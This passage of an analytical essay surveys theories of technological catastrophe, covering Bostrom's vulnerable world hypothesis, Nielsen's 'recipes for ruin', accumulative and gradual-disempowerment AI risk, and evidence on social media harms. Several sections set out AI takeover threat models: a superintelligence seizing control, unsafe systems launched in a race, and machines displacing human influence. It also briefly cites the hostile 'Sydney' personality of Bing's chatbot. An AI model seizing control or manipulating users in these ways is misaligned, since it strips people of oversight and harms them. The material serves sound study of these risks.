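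Collingridge, influenced by Popper, recommended favouring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and avoiding dependence on anything that is hard to undo, rather than trying harder to predict. His approach is a more practical version of von Neumann's long sequence of small decisions. It suits technological shocks fairly well, because a government can keep options open without knowing what the next invention will be. It would fail in a hard takeoff, because within days people might go from knowing too little to being unable to change anything.

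How a company releases an AI model affects whether it can later withdraw it. The company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once people have downloaded and copied the model, nobody can recall it, whatever they later learn about its effects.

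## The risk that one unforeseen invention proves ruinous

Once an invention is known, it is as hard to withdraw as an AI model that has been copied. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black, and cannot put any back. Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

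### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom's main example changes one fact of physics. In it, Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce.

Szilard would have tried to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Whether or not he told them, physics would have kept advancing until an inventive student could work out the method.

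Suppose he then won over Einstein and Roosevelt, as he really did, and Roosevelt banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government could not have explained the ban without giving the secret away. Dismissed physicists would have tried to guess it, and some would have succeeded. A few of those would have told colleagues to impress them, or published the method because they opposed the ban. Foreign scientists would have discovered it independently.

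The government might have tried to control the materials instead, but no industrial society can give up metal. Officials could have banned glass and seized batteries, though broken panes and hidden stocks would have remained. Voters would probably have accepted such measures only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and submit to constant police raids and summary executions. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever civilization recovers enough to make glass and batteries again.

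The story isn't evidence that any such invention exists, and physicists now know that this one does not. But nobody in 1932 could have ruled it out, and no government made fissile material scarce, so Bostrom's appeal to luck is hard to dispute here.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

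1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, especially when states think their security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

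Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the influenza of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15% at most and mostly recovered within a few years.

This threshold describes a global catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, which concerns existential catastrophe, but does not rely on it. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilization is doomed, because people might leave the default condition in time, or a later invention might provide a defence and end the period of vulnerability.

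### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What the technology does | Bostrom's example | What might protect people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Gives a few powerful actors strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A safe nuclear first strike | Effective global governance |
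| 2b | Gives a great many people reasons to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Much worse global warming | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | Carries a hidden risk that devastates civilization by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution before the first use |

A Type 1 technology makes it either very easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had sought both nuclear and biological weapons.

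*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how the risk grows with the number of actors who have a civilization-ending technology. Let E be the number of actors, and P the probability that each of them sets it off in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If the technology never fails, the chance of surviving a year is (1 − P)^E. With a million actors and a P of one in a million, that chance is 37%, and civilization has an even chance of ending within about eight months. With a thousand actors and the same P, it would take nearly 700 years to reach even odds. A single actor who is certain to use the technology ends civilization at once, however responsible the others are.

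Type 2a concerns ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s each superpower could hide enough missiles, largely in submarines, to retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have escaped the worst, and fear alone might have started a war. This scenario is not very far-fetched. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that, for a time, the navy knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were.

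In the Type 2b example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so the world warms by 15 or 20°C rather than about 3°C. No individual driver or factory does much harm. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's people into a practice that ruined everyone. Such a disaster could build up slowly, but it still depends on a particular technology. This distinguishes it from the collapse described by the "fragile world hypothesis", in which civilization becomes easier to break as it grows more complex.

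Bostrom bases Type 0 on two calculations by nuclear scientists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, they predicted a yield of six megatons but got fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Human history would have ended in 1945 if the atmosphere had been able to burn and the scientists had made their mistake in the earlier calculation. A case belongs to Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even without rivals. If competition forces them to accept a known risk, the case belongs to Type 2a.

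### One fatal draw in a long series

The risk that some invention proves ruinous grows with the number of inventions. If each of a thousand inventions independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being ruinous, the chance that at least one would be ruinous is about 63%, even though nobody would have good reason to fear any particular one. How far a long run of harmless inventions should lower such estimates is a separate question.

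People who expect a singularity can watch one industry and try to halt one line of research. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, there is no single field to watch, because a ruinous invention could come from a biology laboratory or, since Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technologies, from a new way of organizing crime. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

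Superintelligence may be one of these ruinous inventions. Bostrom gives the race to build it as a possible real case of a Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer might launch an unsafe machine to avoid being overtaken by someone more reckless. But a government that prevented superintelligence would still face the risk from every other invention, and surviving one dangerous invention does not guarantee surviving the next.

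### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's "recipe for ruin", which is cheap and simple enough for any small group to follow, is roughly what Bostrom calls a Type 1 black ball. Nielsen arrived at the idea mostly before he read Bostrom's paper. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a free month could build a device that destroys the world. The question is about physics and existing technology, so people can consider it without first agreeing about what AI will be able to do.

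Nielsen argues that a designer who understands the physics can search for dangerous arrangements of matter, whereas chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. This answers the objection that any small arrangement able to wreck the planet would have come about by chance already. Evolution did produce something of the kind about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria began to release oxygen through photosynthesis and probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. That took far longer than any human emergency, so it is better evidence that a small novelty can transform a planet than that anybody could do it quickly.

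Nielsen came to think that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on the environment as well as on the laws of physics and the current state of technology. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. A chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight, since burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The same spark would be harmless on Earth. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

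An invention's surroundings include the defences against it. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune. The order of invention also matters, because long-range missiles are much less dangerous if an effective shield exists before many states have them. So the same invention could be a black ball in one decade and a grey one in the next. Nielsen allows for "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. He considers a cheap way of making a large black hole logically possible but implausible, and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves.

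He gives three reasons why nobody can argue about such dangers in the usual way, by giving details. The most convincing evidence that a dangerous recipe exists would be the recipe itself, and publishing it would create the danger. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), Taylor's published remarks led at least two people to produce plausible designs, though a shortage of fissile material is still an obstacle to building one.

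A strong argument may also make its own prediction false by leading people to avert the danger, though Szilard's did not. Finally, if the fear is of what superhuman intelligence might discover, no route that a person can describe in detail requires it.

These obstacles make it hard to argue that the danger is small, as well as that it is large. Vagueness about the route to ruin is therefore poor evidence that no route exists, though it isn't evidence for one either. Nielsen thinks people fall back on intuitions from their training. Physicists and chemists have often seen matter do astonishing things, while economists have not. These surprises are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but most of them have not been recipes for ruin.

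### Whether defences will arrive in time

In the simplest urn model, each draw is independent and each ball's colour is fixed. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), objects that inventions change one another's effects. Other draws from the urn, such as cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems, could make an engineered virus less dangerous.

Bostrom had already made much the same correction. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that some might be tied together, so that pulling out one drags out others. He therefore recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The objection counts against the simple picture but does not refute the hypothesis, because one period with a weapon and no adequate defence is enough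 for a catastrophe.

Tabarrok concludes that people should invent faster and on more fronts at once. He argues that if a black ball and its antidote come out together, there is no period of vulnerability. However, drawing several balls at a time helps little unless they make up much of the urn. Suppose the urn holds 1,001 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote, and civilization falls if the black ball comes out in an earlier draw than the antidote. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50% chance of ruin, and drawing eleven at a time reduces it only to 49.5%.

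Faster research helps more if disaster does not immediately follow a dangerous invention. If attackers have a 10% chance of success each year, the chance of catastrophe is 65% over a ten-year wait for a defence and 41% over a five-year wait. But as a reader of Tabarrok's essay replied, a defence must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while vaccines have to reach billions of people, and factories and clinics may not speed up as much as research does. Tabarrok also assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, which is false if dominant recipes exist.

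Tabarrok has stronger doubts about selective slowing. Lasers might offer a cheaper way to enrich uranium, for power stations as well as for bombs, and Bostrom would discourage research on this method. Tabarrok points out that companies building power stations would obey a ban, while a government that wanted bombs would ignore it. A clumsy regulator may delay antidotes along with weapons.

Another objection is that Bostrom mistakes skill for luck. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained much more power to do harm, yet violence between individuals has gradually declined. Nielsen credits better institutions and cooperation, which he describes as a growing supply of safety. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties.

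The nuclear record is hard to interpret, though. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he also cites scholars who think the probability of war was always very low. The treaties work partly because inspectors can look for large, expensive enrichment plants, so they would have been useless against bombs made from glass and batteries.

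Mirror bacteria provide better evidence of skill. These would be artificial organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in the journal *Science* in 2024 and publicly gave up the work. They recognized a possibly ruinous invention before anyone had made it. Stopping was relatively easy for them, though, because curiosity had been their main motive and no enemy was racing them.

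Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will keep fixing problems as they appear, as they did with the ozone layer. He expects this to work in the short term, but it requires dangers to grow slowly enough for institutions to respond in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a burst of AI-driven invention would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although technology can also protect people.

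### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing human motives, policing individuals far more closely, and governing the world effectively. He expects the first two to give only limited protection.

His argument about motives is partly arithmetical. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, and the number is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges from one to a million. Halving the number of willing attackers saves civilization only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of one range, so the risk falls by about 5%, or 10% if there are only three ranges.

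To show what highly effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person each year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output. Policing would have to be universal, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter a group capable of causing the catastrophe. Only global governance could stop states themselves from using a Type 2a technology.

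He also argues that people might have to build such a system before they knew of any black ball. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly off, but whoever later controlled it could switch it on.

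Tabarrok replies that a world government could be as dangerous as the inventions it was meant to control. States have carried out many of the worst massacres in history, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population in the 1970s. A world government that killed the same share of humanity would exceed Bostrom's threshold. A world government trying to stay in power indefinitely would have reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents, and look for destructive weapons of its own. Its rulers would have the power to prevent disasters but might not use it for that purpose.

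Other readers objected that Tabarrok treats an analysis as a recommendation, and they are largely right. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He considers it one reason to favour surveillance and global governance, a reason that is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He acknowledges that they could protect despots, that political progress might end for good if a bad ideology captured a world government, and that either remedy might make civilization more vulnerable. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's summary still says that a general capacity to deal with black balls of this type would require worldwide surveillance.

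Nielsen wonders whether people could design surveillance that suppressed catastrophic threats and guaranteed at least as much liberty as they have now. He is encouraged that Apple has done him little harm, though it knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. But a world authority might not face the competitors and courts that constrain Apple.

Bostrom's threshold covers disasters from which humanity could recover, while a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. A surveillance system that prevented several recoverable disasters could therefore still be a mistake if it made permanent tyranny slightly more likely. This is a good reason to begin with the narrower measures that Bostrom also suggests, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures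 would protect people from only some black balls, perhaps only temporarily, but they would not give any government the means to rule permanently.

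## Harm that accumulates without one decisive event

Bostrom's black ball is a single invention, though nobody can predict which one. Some writers think civilization could fail even without one, because ordinary technologies do moderate damage that people never fully repair. If so, a long run of shocks like the internet and the smartphone could end in an existential catastrophe, although none would be ruinous alone.

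### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. *Decisive risk* comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. *Accumulative risk* comes from many smaller harms that interact and weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse.

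An accumulative catastrophe, like a decisive one, may happen on a particular day. But the event that triggers it would not ruin a healthy society, as a decisive event would, so the real cause is the damage done in the preceding years. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, because each emission is negligible but together they have a significant effect.

Her main example is a "perfect storm" set in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. The first four developments below happen at the same time over many years, and the rest follow quickly.

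1. AI assistants produce personalized propaganda, and each success makes people easier to manipulate the next time. People can no longer tell genuine documents, or even private messages, from forgeries.
2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs.
3. Democratic governments adopt the surveillance methods of authoritarian ones. Citizens censor themselves, suffer discriminatory profiling and stop trusting institutions.
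4. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, trade splits into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets unstable.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once. The unstable markets crash and people riot.
6. Old distrust hinders every attempt to restore order, while faulty AI systems spread the breakdown to hospitals and communications.
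7. Governments with crises at home cannot act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

The story explains well how damage in one area can worsen damage in another, but its trigger doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's claim that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society. The trigger is a blackout across three continents, which would be larger than any in history and would badly hurt a healthy society too.

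The last step also needs more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), points out that evidence for one link in a chain is not evidence for the others. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is much easier than showing that nobody could rebuild afterwards, since people are widely dispersed and live in very different circumstances. If each of the seven steps had an even chance of following from the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability below 1%. A vivid scenario can therefore be unlikely, though this figure isn't an estimate of accumulative risk, since other chains could lead to the same end.

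Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as people saw when COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little reason to expect permanent damage, because the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and had passed its earlier size by the end of 2021.

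Three assumptions separate the two hypotheses.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm starts | One superintelligence with harmful goals | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| How it spreads | The superintelligence can reach almost every part of society | Each system affects some parts of society, and the effects then meet and amplify one another |
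| Why people fail to stop it | The machine gains power faster than they can respond | Each harm leaves institutions less able to repair the next |

Most of the disagreement about accumulative risk concerns the bottom row. If institutions repair each harm before the next arrives, a long series is no more dangerous than a short one. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. This justifies studying both but doesn't make them equally likely. She also acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for calculating how small risks combine.

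### Complexity that breeds fragility

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the policy researcher David Manheim reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on AI. He thinks that technologies with beneficial or mixed effects, the white and grey balls in Bostrom's urn, could together cause a catastrophe as they accumulate. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and neighbours could lend what was missing. A modern farm may need navigation satellites, computer chip factories, and distant servers that calculate which fields to water.

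Suppose a system needs all of its N parts, and each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The chance that the system fails is then

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If a system fails whenever any of its parts fails, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a system with ten parts has a 9.6% chance of failing that year and one with a hundred parts has a 63% chance. If every part has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance for a hundred parts falls to about 1%. Complexity is therefore dangerous mainly when parts have no backups, or when the backups fail together with the parts they replace.

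Manheim argues that both conditions are common. Companies cut spare capacity because it costs money. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Backups that look independent often share a hidden weakness. Carmakers had several suppliers of metallic paint, but discovered in 2011 that all of them bought pigment from one Japanese factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

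Moderate care can make matters worse because it makes failures rarer, so engineers build more on top of a hidden flaw before a failure reveals it. By then the older equipment has been scrapped and the people who knew how to use it have retired.

The hypothesis would be false if new technology made every critical system more robust, if people became so rich that spare capacity cost them almost nothing, or if engineers could easily find hidden weaknesses. Collapse would be complete only if there were no simpler system to fall back on, complexity built up well past the safe level before anything failed, and failures spread or shared a cause. Policing would not help much, because nobody needs to intend any harm. Manheim recommends research on technologies that increase resilience.

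His formal claim is that if technology develops indefinitely, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. This is weaker than it sounds, because the same is true of any event with a fixed yearly risk. The more important question is whether the yearly risk is rising, and the evidence on that is mixed. Farming is far more complex than it was in 1900, yet famine kills a much smaller share of people, partly because the connections that can spread a failure also let traders and governments move food between regions. The pigment shortage mostly left some buyers without the colour they wanted.

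### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anything breaking down. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because all three need them in order to work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies pay people because they need workers, and then make what those people want to buy.

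If machines do the work better and more cheaply, this influence fades. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't. People might stay comfortable for some time through shares or government payments while more and more of the economy serves machines. In a worse case, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

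Culture would change for a similar reason. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, and communities that adopt a ruinous one tend to fail, which limits the damage. AI systems could invent and pass on ideas without that limit. An early hint of this was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and a short prompt could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

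Governments have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated police could ignore its citizens at even less risk to itself.

The obvious remedies may only create a new form of the same problem. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people will depend entirely on the state at a time when it no longer needs them. All of this could happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

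The oil states are the best evidence for this argument, but Norway suggests a limit to it. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it had elections and independent courts before it had oil. Good institutions can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to work, serve in the army and run the government, so it has not faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

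Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss would be permanent is harder to assess. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions to machines is not an existential catastrophe as long as people can still take those decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues answer that automated surveillance and policing would remove revolution as a last resort.

This scenario requires machines that surpass people at almost every kind of work, which writers on the singularity also expect, so it is less like a series of unforeseen inventions than it first appears. It would look much like a soft takeoff with no particular day on which people lose control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a version in which widespread use of AI leaves people without jobs and then without the means to live. In that model, much of the protection has to come after AI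 is in use, from managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

### What smartphones and social media have done so far

Billions of people have lived with smartphones and social media for over a decade, which allows a partial test. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose who stops using a platform. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 54% of it.

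In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the November 2018 US elections. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then worked with academics on larger experiments around the 2020 election. Some compared people who left one of these platforms for six weeks with people who left for one week. In others, people kept using the platform but, for three months, saw either the newest posts first or about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

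| Change | People in the experiment | Effect on political attitudes | Effect on mood or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | Overall index of polarization 0.16 lower; no clear change in dislike of the other party | 0.09 better |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Polarization almost unchanged | 0.06 better |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Polarization almost unchanged | 0.04 better |
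| Newest posts first, 2020 | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | No detectable change in polarization | Not a main outcome |
| Fewer like-minded sources, 2020 | 23,377 | No detectable change in polarization | Not a main outcome |

Leaving Facebook also had drawbacks. In 2018, people who left knew less about the news than people who stayed, by 0.19 standard deviations. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the political scientist Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for a week in 2019 thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, perhaps because those living in ethnically uniform areas met few members of other groups offline.

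These experiments can't measure all the effects of social media. If one person in a town leaves Facebook, the town's politicians, newspapers and arguments stay the same. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation during the 2020 campaign, so people who kept the ordinary feed may have seen a milder version than usual.

The dispute over whether social media harms teenagers partly concerns the same limitation. In American government surveys, the share of high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in adolescent mental illness. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the research does not support this, and that teenagers who are already troubled may use social media more. In 2019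 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

Haidt's side can answer that comparing heavy and light users misses any harm done to a whole group of friends at once. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided that problem by comparing students at 775 colleges before and after Facebook arrived, which was possible because it opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. The effect is small but credible, and these students were using an early Facebook without smartphones or an endless algorithmic feed.

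Experiments on children are scarce. In a Danish trial of 89 families with 181 children, published in 2024, about half of the families gave up most of their leisure screen time for two weeks. Their children's emotional and behavioural difficulties improved by about half a standard deviation compared with the other children's, but parents did the rating and knew which group they were in. A British comparison of 1,227 pupils at 30 schools, published in 2025, found that well-being was no better at schools that restricted phones. Pupils there used their phones less at school but not less overall. Social media probably harms some adolescents, but the evidence does not establish that it caused most of the rise in distress.

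Evidence about institutions fits the accumulative hypothesis better. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, across American counties between 1995 and 2009. Newspapers that had relied heavily on classified ads cut staff, especially editors who covered politics. Readers did not make up for the lost news elsewhere, and people voted more along party lines. An experiment in which people close their accounts for a month could not detect this effect, because Craigslist changed voting by weakening newspapers.

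Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries to study the spread of mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. Mobile internet lowered approval of governments, but only where the internet was uncensored, and it helped people learn about real corruption. It is debatable whether lower approval makes a society less resilient. Distrust makes it harder for a government to respond to an emergency, but trusting a corrupt government doesn't make citizens safer.

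Together, the studies show small average harms to mood, little short-term effect on polarization, and some lasting damage to local news. None measured a society's ability to recover from a disaster. They show that harms from a technology can spread between institutions, a premise of the accumulative hypothesis, but not that these harms are growing towards collapse.

### Resistance, conflict and the social singularity

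In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objected that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do under pressure. He mainly criticized the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback loop makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, mass unemployment leads to distrust, which leads to worse government, but unemployed people never organize and force a change of course.

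Jedlička lists several processes that could redirect events. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. They also form movements, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI differently, so it is unlikely to spread the same way everywhere. Some people may grow attached to AI companions while others resent machines that limit their freedom. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and a resistance movement of people it has pushed aside.

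The belief that a technological singularity is near could itself cause a sudden change in society, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protest doesn't count. A prediction of superintelligence might therefore prevent it, if the prediction frightened people into stopping the work. The upheaval might also fail, and superintelligence might arrive anyway. In either case, the shock to society would come before anyone had built superintelligence.

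The idea is useful, but Jedlička offers no way to measure when a strong political reaction becomes a singularity. It also fits neither of the two usual accounts of technological danger, because a foreseen endpoint would cause a social shock whose form nobody could predict.

His criticism of the gradual scenarios is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm includes riots and wars, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why they expect resistance to fail. But he is right that both accounts treat conflict almost entirely as a symptom or a nuisance, when it might also change the outcome. Machine-breaking, for example, has had mixed results. The British government crushed the textile workers' revolt, and the machines stayed. But after farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded, the machines did not return on the old scale.

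Two parts of the accumulative case survive the critique. First, conflict can itself be one of the accumulating harms. Jedlička mentions that printing helped spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, which do not suggest a society correcting itself. Second, people could lose the bargaining power they need to resist. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove these advantages, so resistance would have its best chance early, before most people had lost much.

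Jedlička concedes that he does not offer a predictive model and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before an eruption interrupts them. He also warns that escaping earlier technological traps does not guarantee escaping this one. His critique makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it gives no strong reason to think the alternatives are safer.

### Whether societies adapt in time

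The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have time to adjust to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. After researchers invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organizations and laws must change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

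Failures also lead to safeguards. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast. A similar response would weaken one of the connections in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario.

In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that powerful technologies typically have unpredictable social effects. Most observers had not expected some chatbot users to develop delusions, and the election manipulation that many predicted had not happened. They conclude that governments should build resilience instead of relying on forecasts, and admit that their first essay should have applied this approach to diffuse harms as well as to catastrophes.

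Narayanan and Kapoor use computer security as their main precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and released fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders also used the same flaw-finding tools as attackers, and used them better because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers need not wait for the rest of society to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, because doing so requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money.

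Manheim's argument implies that societies will underinvest in resilience, since everyone benefits from it and nobody has much reason to pay for it. Societies also adapt slowly when they adapt at all. Australia barred children under 16 from most large social media platforms in December 2025, about 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public. Unlike electricity, social media and AI may make legislatures worse at regulating them, by damaging the news and public debate that good regulation depends on.

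Slow economic change does not settle the question either, because both sides should expect good employment figures in the early years. Narayanan and Kapoor report that American unemployment is below 5% and that growth is ordinary, which fits both their view and gradual disempowerment. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task.

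In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. If the project is right, a decisive event might come before smaller harms had time to accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their guide that self-improving AI would still face obstacles in the outside world, but they accepted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself this way. The share of AI research done by AI has since risen quickly, so this qualification matters more than it did in 2025.

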